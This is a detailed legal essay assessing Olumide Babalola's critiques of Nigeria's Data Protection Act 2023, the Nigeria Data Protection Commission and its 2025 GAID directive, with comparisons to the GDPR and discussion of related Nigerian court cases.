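# Olumide Babalola on the Nigeria Data Protection Act 2023 and the Nigeria Data Protection Commission

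## Babalola, the 2023 Act and the Commission it created

The Nigeria Data Protection Act 2023 (the Act) is Nigeria's first principal statute on personal data. The earlier general rules came from a government agency, not parliament. President Bola Tinubu signed the Act on 12 June 2023. It governs how companies, public bodies and individuals may use information about identifiable people, and it established a regulator, the Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC, or the Commission). Its drafters took much of the wording from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

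Olumide Babalola, a Nigerian privacy lawyer, litigant and scholar, has written about the Act since it became law. He welcomes it but thinks it has avoidable defects. In a 2023 review, he expected the Commission to resolve most of the outstanding issues through guidance notes and regulations. In a later article on a Supreme Court ruling, he looked to the courts to limit the damage done by provisions copied from the GDPR.

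### Career, interests and main texts

Babalola is managing partner of the law firm Olumide Babalola LP and a co-founder of the Digital Rights Lawyers Initiative, which has brought several privacy cases. When Babalola published *The constitutional origins of the right to privacy in Nigeria* (2025), he was a doctoral researcher at the University of Portsmouth and chaired the Nigerian Bar Association's Data Protection Committee. He has since finished the doctorate, and he signed a 2026 article on the Commission with the letters PhD.

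He has also tried to change the law by suing. In 2021, as he recalls in *The Sweet and Sour Parts of the ECOWAS Court's Decision*, he asked the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) court to order Nigeria to enact a comprehensive data protection law. Nigeria had agreed in a 2010 regional treaty to create a legal framework for personal data. The government replied that its existing laws met this obligation. Also in 2021, the Court of Appeal at Ibadan decided a Digital Rights Lawyers Initiative case in which Babalola had argued in the appellant's brief that data protection is part of the constitutional right to privacy.

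Babalola's firm has a commercial stake in the subject. BusinessDay's report of *Olumide Babalola LP & Anor v. True Software Scandinavia AB and Anor* describes the firm as a Data Protection Compliance Organisation (DPCO), a private firm that the regulator licenses to audit and advise those who handle personal data. In that case, the firm and a second applicant sued a company behind the caller-identification app Truecaller and also named the regulator at the time as a respondent. They lost, and the judge held that the app's users, who had agreed to share their contact lists, were the ones responsible for any intrusion.

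Babalola's opinions do not always favour his own interests. Before the Act, he criticised the DPCO system, from which his firm could earn fees, because it allows the same firm to check a client's compliance and sell that client advice. He compared this to being paid to both prosecute and defend the same person. His complaint about section 33 of the Act, which allows the Commission to "license" compliance firms, is closer to a professional interest. He prefers the word "accredit" for law firms because lawyers already hold a licence to practise. The complaint can be read as a defence of lawyers' professional territory as well as a comment on drafting.

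His 2023 review sorts the Act's provisions into good, bad and ugly, using "ugly" for those that need urgent clarification from the Commission. In December 2023 he and Paolo Balboni, a professor at Maastricht University, published the *Annotated Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023*. According to TheNigeriaLawyer, this commentary explains the Act's clauses and compares them with the GDPR. In a 2024 academic paper he treated the Act as a legal transplant, a statute taken from one legal system into another. He has since published shorter pieces on Nigerian legal news websites. Several deal with the Commission's *General Application and Implementation Directive (GAID) 2025*, which sets out detailed rules under the Act.

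### From the NDPR to the Act

Nigeria took nearly two decades to pass a data protection statute. *Nigeria's data protection legal and institutional model* (Babalola, 2022; published online in 2021) gives the fullest account of the early failures. Babalola dates the first attempt to a 2005 bill that was mostly about cybercrime. A 2010 bill, the first devoted wholly to personal data, got no further than its first reading, and others failed over the following years. Parliament did pass a bill in 2019, drafted with help from the Council of Europe, but the president withheld his assent.

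By then the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) had filled the gap itself by issuing the Nigeria Data Protection Regulation (NDPR) on 25 January 2019. The NDPR is subsidiary legislation, meaning rules an agency makes under powers given to it by a statute. Babalola doubted that NITDA had such a power. Its founding act of 2007 allowed it to issue guidelines on electronic governance and to monitor electronic data interchange, the automated exchange of business information, but he argued that neither power covered regulating personal data. If he was right, the country's main data protection instrument and the penalties under it had no secure legal basis.

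Babalola also found the NDPR's contents inadequate. It left out legitimate interest, the ground on which a business may use data for its own purposes if the individual's rights do not outweigh them. It had no clear provisions on the supervisory authority's independence. It relied on yearly audits, and NITDA reported that 635 organisations filed one between 2019 and 2020, only 17 of them public bodies. Babalola knew of no empirical evidence that the audits had improved compliance.

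Redress was even weaker. The NDPR provided for an Administrative Redress Panel to investigate complaints, without limiting the right to go to court. In December 2020 the Federal High Court nevertheless ruled, in a case brought by the Digital Rights Lawyers Initiative against Unity Bank, that a victim must complain to the panel before suing. According to Babalola, NITDA had not set up the panel as of May 2021, so claimants could not meet this requirement. He thought the ruling would not survive an appeal, though his link to the losing side is a reason to treat that prediction with some caution.

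The government moved data protection work out of NITDA in February 2022, when it created the Nigeria Data Protection Bureau (NDPB) by executive order. *Nigeria's New Data Protection Act, Explained*, an outline by the privacy research organisation Future of Privacy Forum, links the change to the doubts about NITDA's powers. The Bureau had no statute of its own either. In September 2022 its head announced that it would seek legal support for a new law, as part of a national digital identity project. The Senate passed the resulting bill on 3 May 2023 and the House of Representatives on 24 May.

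Section 64 of the Act turned the Bureau, with its staff, contracts and pending cases, into the Commission. Babalola praised the smooth handover. He had reason to, because the Act settled the question of legal authority he had pressed in 2021, and section 25 added legitimate interest, which had been missing, as a ground for processing personal data.

### The Act beside the GDPR

Both laws use the same three roles. A data controller decides why and how to use personal data, a data processor handles the data on a controller's behalf, and a data subject is the individual to whom the data relates. A controller needs a lawful basis for each use, which must come from a closed list of grounds. The section numbers below come from the *Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023*.

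| Subject | The Act | The GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Sections 2–3: controllers and processors domiciled, resident or operating in Nigeria; anyone processing data there; foreign bodies processing the data of people in Nigeria | Articles 2–3: bodies established in the EU; foreign bodies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there |
| Lawful bases | Section 25: consent, contract, legal obligation, vital interest, public interest, legitimate interest | Article 6: the same six |
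| Individual rights | Sections 34–38: access, correction, erasure, restriction, withdrawal of consent, objection, safeguards against automated decisions, portability | Articles 7(3) and 15–22 |
| Transfers abroad | Sections 41–43: adequate protection for the data, or a listed exception such as consent | Articles 44–49: an official adequacy decision, other safeguards, or a listed exception |
| Regulator's powers | Sections 5–6, 33 and 46–48: registration, licensing of DPCOs, investigations, orders, compensation, penalties | Articles 57–58: investigations, orders, fines; compensation comes through the courts under Article 82 |
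| Maximum penalty | Section 48: ₦10 million or 2% of the previous year's gross revenue, whichever is greater, for controllers and processors "of major importance"; ₦2 million or 2% for others | Article 83: €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; €10 million or 2% for less serious breaches |

The class of controllers and processors "of major importance" has no equivalent in the GDPR. It covers organisations operating in Nigeria that handle either the data of more people than a threshold set by the Commission, or data of particular value to the country's economy, society or security. They must register with the Commission under section 44, and controllers in the class must appoint a data protection officer under section 32.

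An organisation with annual gross revenue above ₦500 million faces the same maximum penalty in either class, because two per cent of its revenue is more than ₦10 million. The fixed sums matter only for small organisations. The Future of Privacy Forum put ₦10 million at about 22,000 US dollars in 2023. For a multinational, the maximum depends on what "annual gross revenue" covers, and the drafters, unlike the EU, did not specify worldwide revenue. Disobeying one of the Commission's compliance orders is also a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison under section 49.

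The Act's territorial reach is wider than the GDPR's in one respect, because it can cover a foreign company that has not aimed its services at Nigeria. It is narrower in another respect than that of the NDPR, which also covered Nigerian citizens living abroad. Babalola had called enforcement of that rule illusory, and section 2 of the Act omits it. The Commission partly revived the rule in article 1(4) of the GAID, which lists citizens abroad among the people entitled to rights under the Act but limits the duties owed to them to what international law and mutual legal assistance allow. Templars' *NDPC Issues the Nigeria Data Protection Act General Application and Implementation Directive* (2025), a law firm's briefing, treats the article as an apparent expansion of the statute. A foreign company could reasonably contest the article, because the Act prevails in any conflict under article 3(2)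 of the GAID.

The Act retains a gap that Babalola had noticed in the NDPR, which did not specify which court should hear claims. In 2020 the High Court of Ogun State twice declined cases in favour of the Federal High Court. Section 65 of the Act defines "court" only as any court of competent jurisdiction. Babalola points out that an individual could bring a claim for damages under section 51 in a Magistrates' Court, while a challenge to the Commission's orders under section 50 belongs in a High Court. He would have preferred the Act to name the High Court or the Federal High Court, as the Freedom of Information Act 2011 does.

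The Commission has since tried to make the kind of fix Babalola hoped for. Article 47 of the GAID allows a person to bring a privacy claim in the nearest Federal or State High Court. But the article is subject to binding precedent and is written mainly for suits to enforce fundamental rights, so it leaves ordinary claims for damages under section 51 largely unchanged.

### Whether the NDPR survived

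In his 2023 review, Babalola also raised a problem of overlap, because Parliament had passed a principal statute without repealing the stopgap NDPR. Section 64(2)(f) kept NITDA's and the Bureau's existing rules in effect, as if the Commission had made them, until they "expire or are repealed, replaced, reassembled or altered". He asked for clarification of the NDPR's status to avoid confusion.

The Future of Privacy Forum also concluded that the NDPR and its 2020 Implementation Framework remained in force alongside the Act, and its comparison shows how their requirements differ. The NDPR required every controller to appoint a data protection officer, while the Act requires this only of controllers of major importance. The Framework treated a child as someone under 13, but the Act raises the age to 18. The Framework also allowed websites to infer consent to cookies from continued browsing,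 whereas section 26 of the Act does not treat silence or inactivity as consent. Section 63 gives the Act priority over inconsistent laws, which resolves direct conflicts. It helps less where the older rules only add a duty, such as appointing a data protection officer, because a company can obey both.

The Commission responded by issuing the GAID on 20 March 2025. Under article 3(3), the Commission "shall cease to apply" the NDPR as a legal instrument for regulating data protection, but anything done under the NDPR before the GAID's issue remains valid. The law firm AELEX, in *The Nigeria Data Protection Act General Application and Implementation Directive 2025* (2025), gives 19 September 2025 as the day the GAID took effect. Article 3(3) ties the end of the NDPR to the GAID's issue rather than its commencement, so on a strict reading the Commission stopped applying the NDPR six months before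 the replacement rules applied.

Practitioners mostly considered the matter settled. Templars headed its summary of article 3(3) "Cancellation", and Anigbogu wrote in *From principles to practice* that the GAID had expressly replaced the NDPR. Babalola (2025) disagreed, arguing in *Article 3(3) of the NDPA GAID 2025 Has Not Repealed the Nigeria Data Protection Regulation 2019* that a regulator's decision to stop using an instrument is an enforcement policy and does not annul it. He relied on Court of Appeal authority that a repeal needs clear words and that judges will not presume one. He reasoned that courts and other agencies could therefore still apply the NDPR, and that a company under investigation might try to cite it in its defence.

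He is right that the Commission did not use the word "repeal". But his article does not address section 64(2)(f), the strongest argument against it. That section keeps the old rules in force until they are repealed *or replaced*, and treats them in the meantime as the Commission's own. An agency can ordinarily replace its own rules, and the GAID covers much of the same ground as the NDPR. The remaining doubt is whether the GAID has enough legal force to replace the NDPR. Babalola sees it as arguably an administrative guideline, too weak to displace subsidiary legislation, but the Commission issued it under section 61, the power to make regulations, as well as section 62, the power to issue directives. Neither side cites a court ruling on the point. The dispute has little practical effect, because a defence based on the NDPR would fail anyway wherever the Act is inconsistent with it.

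Babalola has become less confident since 2023 that guidance can fix the Act's problems. After the GAID came out, he objected that its article 17(8), on implied consent, creates new law when the Commission was supposed to explain the Act. In his 2026 article, he wrote that some contradictions in the Commission's regulation, which he had first raised in February 2024 and raised again that December, were still unresolved and that new ones had appeared.

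## Lawful grounds for using data and the rights of individuals

Babalola devoted most of his 2023 review to the lawful grounds for using personal data, people's rights over that data and the ways to enforce them. He gave his strongest praise to the Act's inclusion of legitimate interest as a ground, and called its absence perhaps the most striking fault of the NDPR.

### Legitimate interest

Under section 25(1)(b)(v), an organisation may process data where this is necessary for its own legitimate interests or those of a third party that receives the data. Section 25(2) excludes an interest if it overrides the person's rights and interests, if it is incompatible with one of the other grounds (consent aside), or if the person would not reasonably expect the use. Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR contains the same balancing test, and the GDPR's recitals mention reasonable expectations, but the GDPR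 has no equivalent of the incompatibility rule. Unlike section 25, the GDPR also stops public authorities from relying on this ground for their official tasks.

It would make little sense for a bank to ask for consent before scanning its customers' payments for signs of theft, because a thief in control of an account could refuse. The bank has a real interest in preventing fraud, and most customers would expect the checks. If it uses only the records it needs, it has a good case under section 25 for scanning without consent. That case would not cover selling an advertiser a list of the customers who gamble, because customers would not expect the sale and their interest in keeping the information private outweighs the bank's interest in the income.

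TechCabal's *Nigeria has suffered several data breaches recently* (2023) also reported a criticism of the new ground, that the Act does not clearly define "legitimate interest". An undefined ground could become a loophole, because the organisation itself first decides whether its purpose qualifies. Vincent Olatunji, the head of the new Commission, replied that the ground was for uses that none of the other five covers, and that it would suffice only if it did not conflict with them. His reply explains when an organisation might use legitimate interest, but not what counts as one. The GDPR does not define the term either, and the three exclusions in section 25(2) are a better answer to the critics than Olatunji's.

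Section 25(2) of the Act sets the test for an interest, but the procedure for assessing one, which Babalola credited to the Act, came later from the Nigeria Data Protection Commission. Article 26 of the GAID requires a written assessment before processing starts, and Schedule 8 provides a form. The form's questions cover the purpose of the processing, whether less data or a less intrusive method would do, and the likely effect on people. They closely follow the UK regulator's template and even use its phrase "special category data", which does not appear in the Nigerian Act. The form reduces the risk of a loophole because an organisation must justify its choice before it acts and again at audit.

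Other parts of the GAID make legitimate interest harder to rely on than the Act does. Controllers must eliminate processing that may overreach people's rights, particularly if it may lead to behavioural monitoring, and the bank's fraud checks are a kind of behavioural monitoring. Article 26 also seems to require a controller to document a second lawful basis that is compatible with the interest. If so, legitimate interest could almost never be used on its own, contrary to Olatunji's explanation. Section 25(2)(b) of the Act excludes interests that are incompatible with the other grounds, but it does not require the controller to have one of those grounds as well.

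When the Commission published a draft of the GAID in 2024, Babalola asked for examples of acceptable interests and suggested direct marketing, fraud detection and IT security, among others. Article 26 of the final version has no such list. The Commission took the opposite view on direct marketing, requiring consent for all of it in article 18. A marketing company could contest this requirement, because section 36 of the Act gives people a right to object to direct marketing at any time. That right would add little if every marketer already needed consent that people could withdraw.

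### Consent and its withdrawal

Babalola called the right to withdraw consent, in section 35, an "ingenious addition", though he noted that it resembles the rights to object and to restrict processing. The NDPR already required controllers to tell people, before they consented, that they could withdraw, but the Act put the right in a statute, under its own heading. Section 35 also follows article 7(3) of the GDPR, including the rule that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

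The right to withdraw consent adds protection beyond the right to object. A person can withdraw consent without giving a reason, and the controller must then stop processing the data unless it has another lawful basis. By contrast, a controller can usually defeat an objection under section 36 by showing that a public interest or other legitimate grounds override the person's rights.

Babalola later disagreed with the Commission about what counts as consent. Article 17(8) of the GAID accepts implied consent in two situations. Someone who takes part in a public event may be treated as agreeing to the use of photographs in a report of it, and someone who closes a privacy notice blocking a web page may be treated as agreeing to the processing needed for the site's basic functions. *Implied Consent Under NDPA-GAID* argues that neither situation fits section 65 of the Act, which defines consent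 as a "specific, informed, and unambiguous indication" of agreement. Babalola also objected that the Commission had not defined a public event.

Babalola's argument about the web notice is stronger. A visitor who closes the notice may only want to read the page, and article 17(9) requires a clear option to accept or decline wherever consent is needed. Photographs at events are a less clear case, because the UK guidance he quotes gives the Commission some support. It allows implied methods of consent in informal offline situations, provided that a positive act makes the person's agreement clear. Organisers could often rely on legitimate interest instead, since people at a public event usually expect photographs of it. As a fallback, Babalola proposed confining implied consent to extreme cases such as emergencies, but the vital interest ground already covers most of those.

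### Whom the Act binds and protects

Section 65 of the Act includes individuals in its definition of a data controller, as the GDPR does. Babalola welcomed this because he had often discussed whether data protection law applied to private persons and had always had to rely on foreign law for the answer. The Act and the GDPR both exempt purely personal or household activity, but section 3(1) of the Act removes the exemption if the activity violates someone's fundamental right to privacy.

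The Commission went further in Article 6 of the GAID, which holds private individuals accountable for conduct such as letting an app read their phone contacts. The judge in the Truecaller case blamed users for the same conduct. Article 5(2) applies several sections of the Act to exempt activities, including the section on data protection officers. Babalola objected to the draft version, arguing that section 3(1) takes household activity outside the Act altogether, and asked whether people would now need a data protection officer at home. His reading of section 3(1) is sound where nobody's privacy has been violated, and the final GAID did not correct the point. But people would not need an officer at home, because only controllers of major importance need one and Schedule 7 leaves household activity out of that class.

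His objection to the Act's definition of a data subject, "an individual to whom personal data relates", is weaker. Babalola cited a dictionary and a 1998 Supreme Court decision, *Ibrahim v Judicial Service Committee*, to argue that "individual" can include a company. He concluded that companies might claim the Act's protection, whereas the GDPR avoids the question by referring to a "natural person".

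The rest of section 65, however, suggests that "individual" means only a natural person. It defines a controller as "an individual, private entity" or one of several public bodies, and the separate mention of private entities would be unnecessary if "individual" already covered them. It also describes personal data by reference to an individual's physical, genetic and psychological identity. Article 42 of the GAID supports this narrower reading by describing personal data as belonging to the natural person to whom it relates. A company would have little chance of persuading a court that it counts as an individual.

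It is less clear whether the Act protects the data of dead people. Babalola wanted it to settle this, because the Court of Appeal had left a similar question about privacy unanswered in *CCB v Nwankwo* (2018). The GDPR's recitals exclude deceased people but let member states make their own rules. Neither the Act nor the GAID addresses the point, so a family that wanted to stop a hospital from publishing a dead relative's records would have to argue from the word "individual" alone, or find a remedy in another area of law.

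### Sensitive data and children

The Act gives some data extra protection because its exposure can lead to discrimination or more serious harm. Section 30 allows an organisation to process this sensitive data only on one of nine grounds, which do not include legitimate interest. Section 65 lists "sex life" as sensitive data but not sexual orientation, while Article 9 of the GDPR lists both.

A 2020 bill had listed sexual orientation as sensitive data, and Babalola wrote that replacing it with "sex life" showed a lack of understanding of why such data needs protection. He distinguished orientation, which concerns identity, from sex life, which concerns activities and relationships. Because the Act omits orientation, an employer that recorded a worker's orientation could argue that the ordinary grounds in section 25 were enough, which matters particularly because Nigeria criminalises same-sex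 relations.

A court could reject that argument by reading "sex life" broadly. The EU's 1995 data protection directive also referred only to sex life, and the EU added sexual orientation when it replaced the directive with the GDPR. That history can support either side, since the older phrase may already have covered orientation or the EU may have found it too narrow. Babalola noted that the Commission could fix the problem under section 30(2), which lets it add categories of sensitive data, a power he praised elsewhere in his review. The Commission did not use that power for this purpose in the GAID.

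He also found the Act inconsistent on children. Section 65 adopts the definition in the Child's Rights Act, under which a child is anyone below 18, while section 31(5) mentions the age of 13. Babalola read section 31(5) as making children under 13 incapable of consenting, but in the *Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023* the subsection directs the Commission to make regulations for children "of 13 years and above" who request online services themselves.

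The two ages, 18 and 13, can coexist. Section 31(1) requires a parent or guardian's agreement whenever an organisation relies on consent to use the data of anyone under 18. Section 31(5) allows a special rule on online services for those aged 13 to 17. Article 8 of the GDPR similarly sets a default age of 16 for online services, which member states may lower to 13. The Nigerian version is incomplete because the special rule depends on regulations. Babalola asked the Commission in 2024 to clarify the ages, but the GAID does not mention 13. Until the Commission acts, it is safer for a social media company to obtain a parent's consent for a 16-year-old user.

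### Undefined terms, availability and portability

Babalola listed terms that the drafters left undefined, including profiling, third party, recipient, genetic data, anonymisation, vital interest and cross-border transfer. He feared that Nigerians would again have to look to Europe for definitions, which he called "legislative neo-colonialism". The GDPR defines the first four, so the drafters could have adapted those definitions along with the rest. It does not define vital interest in its list of terms, and European law would be of limited help there.

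The list of definitions in article 52 of the GAID includes none of these terms. Article 24, however, allows processing on the ground of vital interest only if it is necessary to protect life or livelihood, there is a legitimate expectation of it, and others could call the organisation negligent or reckless for failing to act. "Livelihood" makes the ground wider than in Europe, where the GDPR's recitals refer to interests essential for life. Babalola had also asked for a definition of "domiciliation" suited to companies, based on incorporation or a local office. The Commission instead defined it as living or permanently residing in a place.

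He was more positive about section 24(2), which requires controllers to ensure the availability of personal data as well as its confidentiality and integrity. He thought this effectively allowed people to sue an organisation that could not produce their data when asked. The GDPR also requires availability, but as part of its security rules in Article 32, while the Act includes it among its basic principles. Schedule 1 of the GAID supports his reading, since it requires data to be available for access and portability requests. A claim for damages under section 51 would still need proof of injury, loss or harm.

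Portability is the right to obtain one's data in a reusable format and take it to another provider. Article 20 of the GDPR grants it directly, for data a person has provided under consent or a contract. Section 38(1) of the Act only allows the Commission to "make regulations establishing" the right, although section 38(2) describes what it includes. Babalola called the right impotent and warned that it would be cosmetic without clarification.

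The GAID answers this objection more fully than it answers the others. Article 37 states that a data subject has a right to portability, limits it mainly to data provided under consent or a contract, and generally excludes public duties. It sets no deadlines or rules on cost, though section 38(3) allows the Commission to prescribe both. If the GAID were only an administrative guideline, as Babalola has suggested, a controller could also argue that the Commission had still not made the regulations that section 38 requires.

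### Courts and time limits

Babalola criticised the phrase "court of competent jurisdiction" as vague. The 2024 draft of the GAID named the courts that could hear privacy claims, but he called the subject "a no-go area for a subsidiary legislation" and said only a court's ruling could settle it. He also noted that the draft left out the National Industrial Court, which hears employment disputes. The final version omits it too.

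He also asked the Commission to make clear that victims can sue without complaining to it first. He cited *Okafor v Okafor*, a 2022 decision of the High Court of Lagos State, as conflicting with the Unity Bank ruling. Article 39 of the GAID calls the right to complain "a threshold right of redress", which a defendant might cite to support the Unity Bank approach. The Act's wording favours claimants, because section 46 provides that a person "may" complain and section 51 does not require a complaint before a claim for damages.

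Section 54(1) of the Act sets a three-month time limit on suits against the Commission, its council and its staff, and section 54(2) requires one month's written notice before such a suit. Babalola argued that the time limit contradicts the Act's aim of protecting fundamental rights, since Nigerian courts disapprove of time limits on such claims, but he wrongly cited section 54(2) as its source. Neither rule applies to other suits, such as a customer's suit against a bank or a shop.

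The limit could still hurt someone whose data the Commission mishandled. Because claimants must give notice a month before suing, that person has about two months to find a lawyer and serve the notice. A claimant could rely on the constitutional right to privacy instead, because the rules of court exempt fundamental rights cases from limitation statutes.

### Data protection as a constitutional right

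Section 37 of the Constitution guarantees the privacy of citizens, their homes, correspondence and telephone conversations, but does not mention personal data. If data protection forms part of this right, a claimant can use the special procedure for fundamental rights, in which courts decide mainly on sworn written statements. The claimant must then show an interference with privacy, rather than the injury, loss or harm required by section 51 of the Act. Parliament would also have less freedom to weaken the protection, because section 45 of the Constitution permits only limits that are reasonably justifiable in a democratic society for purposes such as public safety. However, because section 37 refers to "citizens", a defendant might argue that it does not protect foreigners in Nigeria, whom the Act does protect.

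The main authority is the Court of Appeal's 2021 decision in the Digital Rights Lawyers Initiative's suit against the National Identity Management Commission, which runs the national identity database. Babalola had argued this point in that case. On 18 September 2025, the High Court of Lagos State extended the principle to the 2023 Act in *Bonje v Guaranty Trust Bank* (Abbas, 2026, *A Data Privacy Breach Is Now Enforceable As A Constitutional Right*).

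Rebecca Bonje used the bank's app to send ₦5.6 million to a property seller, who said the money had not arrived. The bank gave her a statement of account and, after her lawyers wrote to the bank, a second one from which several transactions were missing. She sued under the fundamental rights procedure, arguing that the bank had breached section 24(1)(e), which requires accurate and complete data, and thereby violated her right to privacy. The bank replied that this was an ordinary dispute between a bank and its customer.

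Justice Oresanya relied on the 2021 decision and held that the protections in the Act generally fall under section 37. He found the bank liable for breaching both. He also held that a defendant cannot choose which cause of action an injured person pursues, which weakens the argument that claimants must first go to the regulator.

Abbas presents the ruling as a third option for victims, in addition to a complaint to the Commission or an ordinary civil suit. The ruling is a useful precedent, but a limited one, because other High Courts need not follow it and the bank made the judge's task easier by producing no documents to support its denials. The reasoning is also so broad that it could turn almost any clerical error in a customer's records into a constitutional violation, and an appeal court may want to narrow it.

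### The Prince Ebeano suit

Babalola had tried the same constitutional route two years earlier, in one of the first suits under the Act. DNL Legal and Style's *Personal Data breach* (2023) reports that in August 2023 he sued two men as owners of Prince Ebeano Supermarket, a large Lagos retailer where he was a customer. The shop had posted a notice that an error during a software upgrade had affected its customer database and that it temporarily could not add loyalty points. Babalola then looked for evidence of compliance and said he found no privacy notice on the website, no compliance audit filed since 2019 and no contact person for data protection.

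He asked the High Court of Lagos State to declare that the owners had interfered with his right to privacy under section 37 and had broken several duties in the Act. The table matches his main allegations to those duties.

| Allegation | Duty in the Act | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The shop stored his data in undisclosed software | Section 24(1)(a): process data fairly, lawfully and transparently | The Act does not expressly require a controller to name its software |
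| It gave him too little information when it collected his data | Section 27(1): inform people before collecting data from them | The Act was less than two months old, so the date of collection matters |
| Its website had no privacy policy | Section 27(3): put the required information in a privacy policy | Few, if the facts were as he described |
| It did not notify the Commission | Section 40(2): report a breach within 72 hours if it is likely to put people's rights at risk | He would have to show a likely risk |
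| It did not inform customers through newspapers or social media | Section 40(3): inform those affected immediately if the risk is high | He would have to show a high risk |

The privacy policy claim looks the strongest. The breach claims are harder to prove, because the notice referred to a software error and lost access to loyalty points, with no suggestion that anyone had stolen or seen customer data. Section 65 defines a personal data breach as a breach of security, so the owners could have argued that a failed upgrade was not one. The availability duty in section 24(2), which Babalola had praised that summer, fits these facts better, but DNL Legal and Style does not list it among the court orders he sought.

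He also relied on the NDPR for the missing audits, consistent with his view that it remained in force after the Act. He wanted an injunction to stop the shop from using his data until it complied, and he said the suit was a response to low public awareness and Nigerians' reluctance to seek redress for privacy violations. The court had not assigned a judge when the report appeared, and the outcome of the case is unclear.

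## Rules taken from the GDPR on police investigations and transfers abroad

Babalola's complaints about single provisions are part of a broader criticism of how the drafters worked. His *In FRN v Nnamdi Kanu, the Privacy Rights That the NDPA Took* describes the Act as an "ill-considered" and nearly wholesale transplant of the GDPR. In his view, the drafters copied provisions without asking why the EU had adopted them or whether Nigeria had the accompanying safeguards. The title of his 2024 academic paper also describes the Act as "GDPR-Styled" and refers to the "Reverberations of a Legal Transplant".

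Before the Act, Babalola wrote in *The EU GDPR and Nigeria's NDPR* that the 2019 regulation mirrored the GDPR "in every material respect". The charge of wholesale copying needs refining, because several of his other complaints are that the Act's drafters copied too little. They left out the GDPR's definitions of profiling and genetic data, its mention of sexual orientation and its direct grant of a right to portability. Both kinds of complaint make sense if the fault is selective copying, where Nigeria adopts a rule without the parts that made it work in Europe. His main example is the exemption for criminal investigations.

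### What section 3 exempts

Article 2(2)(d) of the GDPR excludes the work of competent authorities in preventing, investigating, detecting or prosecuting crime. European police are still subject to data protection law, because the EU adopted a separate law for them, Directive 2016/680, on the same day as the GDPR. Section 3(2)(a) of the Act exempts this work in almost the same words, but Babalola points out that Nigeria has no equivalent of the Directive. He considers this especially serious in a country where law enforcement officers often violate people's rights.

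Article 2(2)(d) disapplies the whole GDPR, but the opening words of section 3(2) in the *Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023* disapply only "the obligations under Part V, other than sections 24, 25, 32, and 40". Babalola treats section 3(2)(a) as if it disapplied the whole Act. Part V contains many of a controller's main duties, but the rights of individuals, the security rules and the Commission's enforcement powers are in other parts.

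| Subject | Police under the Act | Police under Directive 2016/680 |
|---|---|---|
| Fair, limited and accurate use of data | Section 24 applies | Article 4 |
| Lawful basis | Section 25 applies | Article 8: a task based on law |
| Informing people | Section 27 does not apply | Article 13, with exceptions to protect investigations |
| Impact assessment for high-risk uses | Section 28 does not apply | Article 27 |
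| Sensitive data | Section 30 does not apply | Article 10: only where strictly necessary |
| Access to one's own data | Section 34 applies, with no exception for investigations | Articles 14–15, with exceptions to protect investigations |
| Separating suspects from victims and witnesses | No specific rule | Article 6: as far as possible |
| Reporting data breaches | Section 40 applies | Articles 30–31 |

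Suppose officers copy everything on a suspect's phone, including messages about a friend's illness. Under section 24, they may keep only the data they need for the investigation, and only for as long as they need it. They also owe a duty of care under section 24(3), which applies despite anything to the contrary in the Act or any other law. But the friend's medical information loses the extra protection of section 30, and nobody has to assess the risks before the police adopt the copying software. The Directive would require the police to show that using the medical information is strictly necessary and, as far as possible, to distinguish the friend's data from the suspect's.

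Two definitions in section 65 affect the scope of the exemption. The police must act "in accordance with any applicable law", which means a law enacted by the National Assembly or a state House of Assembly, so an agency's internal rules would not be enough. But that law does not have to contain any privacy safeguards. The very wide definition of "competent authority" includes foreign governments and any public body with regulatory or investigative functions, so a licensing agency looking into a suspected fraud could claim the exemption as easily as the police.

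The exemption could also be read more broadly. Section 3(2) lists section 40 among the Part V duties that survive, but section 40 is in Part VII. A lawyer for the police could argue that the drafters thought they were exempting investigators from more than Part V, since otherwise they had no need to preserve section 40. A judge might also prefer a wide exemption because the right of access in section 34, read literally, lets a suspect ask the police for a copy of the file during an investigation. The better reading still follows the express reference to Part V, particularly as section 3(2) is subject to constitutional rights.

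Babalola therefore overstates what the exemption removes, and the drafters did not simply copy it. His point about the missing law still holds. Nigeria's general rules give investigators too much freedom with sensitive data and may give suspects more access to data than an investigation can tolerate. A dedicated statute could fix both problems. The Commission has less power to fix them, because section 3(4) allows it to issue only a guidance notice where exempt processing violates, or is likely to violate, sections 24 and 25.

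### The Supreme Court's decision in FRN v Kanu

No such statute exists, but Babalola found "a ray of hope" in *Federal Republic of Nigeria v. Nnamdi Kanu* (2023), a decision of the Supreme Court of Nigeria. Nnamdi Kanu leads the Indigenous People of Biafra, a separatist group. Nigerian agents seized him in Kenya and brought him back to Nigeria without extradition proceedings. He then faced 15 charges, mostly under terrorism legislation, and his lawyers asked the Federal High Court to dismiss them.

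In *Untangling FRN v. Kanu*, Ekpenyong describes the rulings that followed. The Federal High Court struck out eight charges and kept seven. The Court of Appeal then discharged Kanu altogether, holding that the abduction had deprived the trial court of jurisdiction. On 15 December 2023 a five-member panel of the Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that how the state brings a defendant to court does not affect the court's power to try the case.

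According to a passage Babalola relies on, police officers violate suspects' rights so routinely that hardly any crime would come to trial if judges dropped every case for that reason. The better response, according to the passage, is to discipline the officers and make them "personally liable in damages". Babalola concludes that someone whose privacy the police have violated should bring a separate fundamental rights suit.

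That passage probably does not bind later courts. A Supreme Court decision binds lower courts on the points needed to decide the case. The appeal was about whether Kanu's trial could go ahead, so the justices did not have to decide whether any officer owed him money. The words "I think" in the passage also suggest an opinion about policy. Babalola attributes the passage to the court without naming the justice, although at least two members of the panel gave their own reasons. Justice Garba delivered the lead judgment, and Ekpenyong quotes separate reasoning by Justice Agim on the Extradition Act.

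A claimant could reply, with some support from the lead judgment, that the court let the trial continue partly because another remedy existed. According to TheNigeriaLawyer, Justice Garba called the invasion of Kanu's home irresponsible and said the remedy for a suspect whose house the police destroy is civil proceedings. A High Court judge would take such remarks seriously even if they were not strictly binding.

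Section 3(2) had left constitutional rights intact, so a suspect could already sue for a violation of privacy before the decision. The decision therefore did not restore rights that the Act had taken away, although the title of Babalola's article suggests it did. Babalola also overlooks a remedy in the Act itself. Sections 24 and 25 still bind the police, so a suspect harmed by a breach of either can claim damages under section 51.

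Neither kind of suit is likely to change police behaviour much. According to the passage Babalola quotes, courts also admit evidence from illegal searches, so an unlawful search of a phone can still help convict its owner. To seek damages, the owner then has to pay for a second case, possibly against an officer who cannot afford them.

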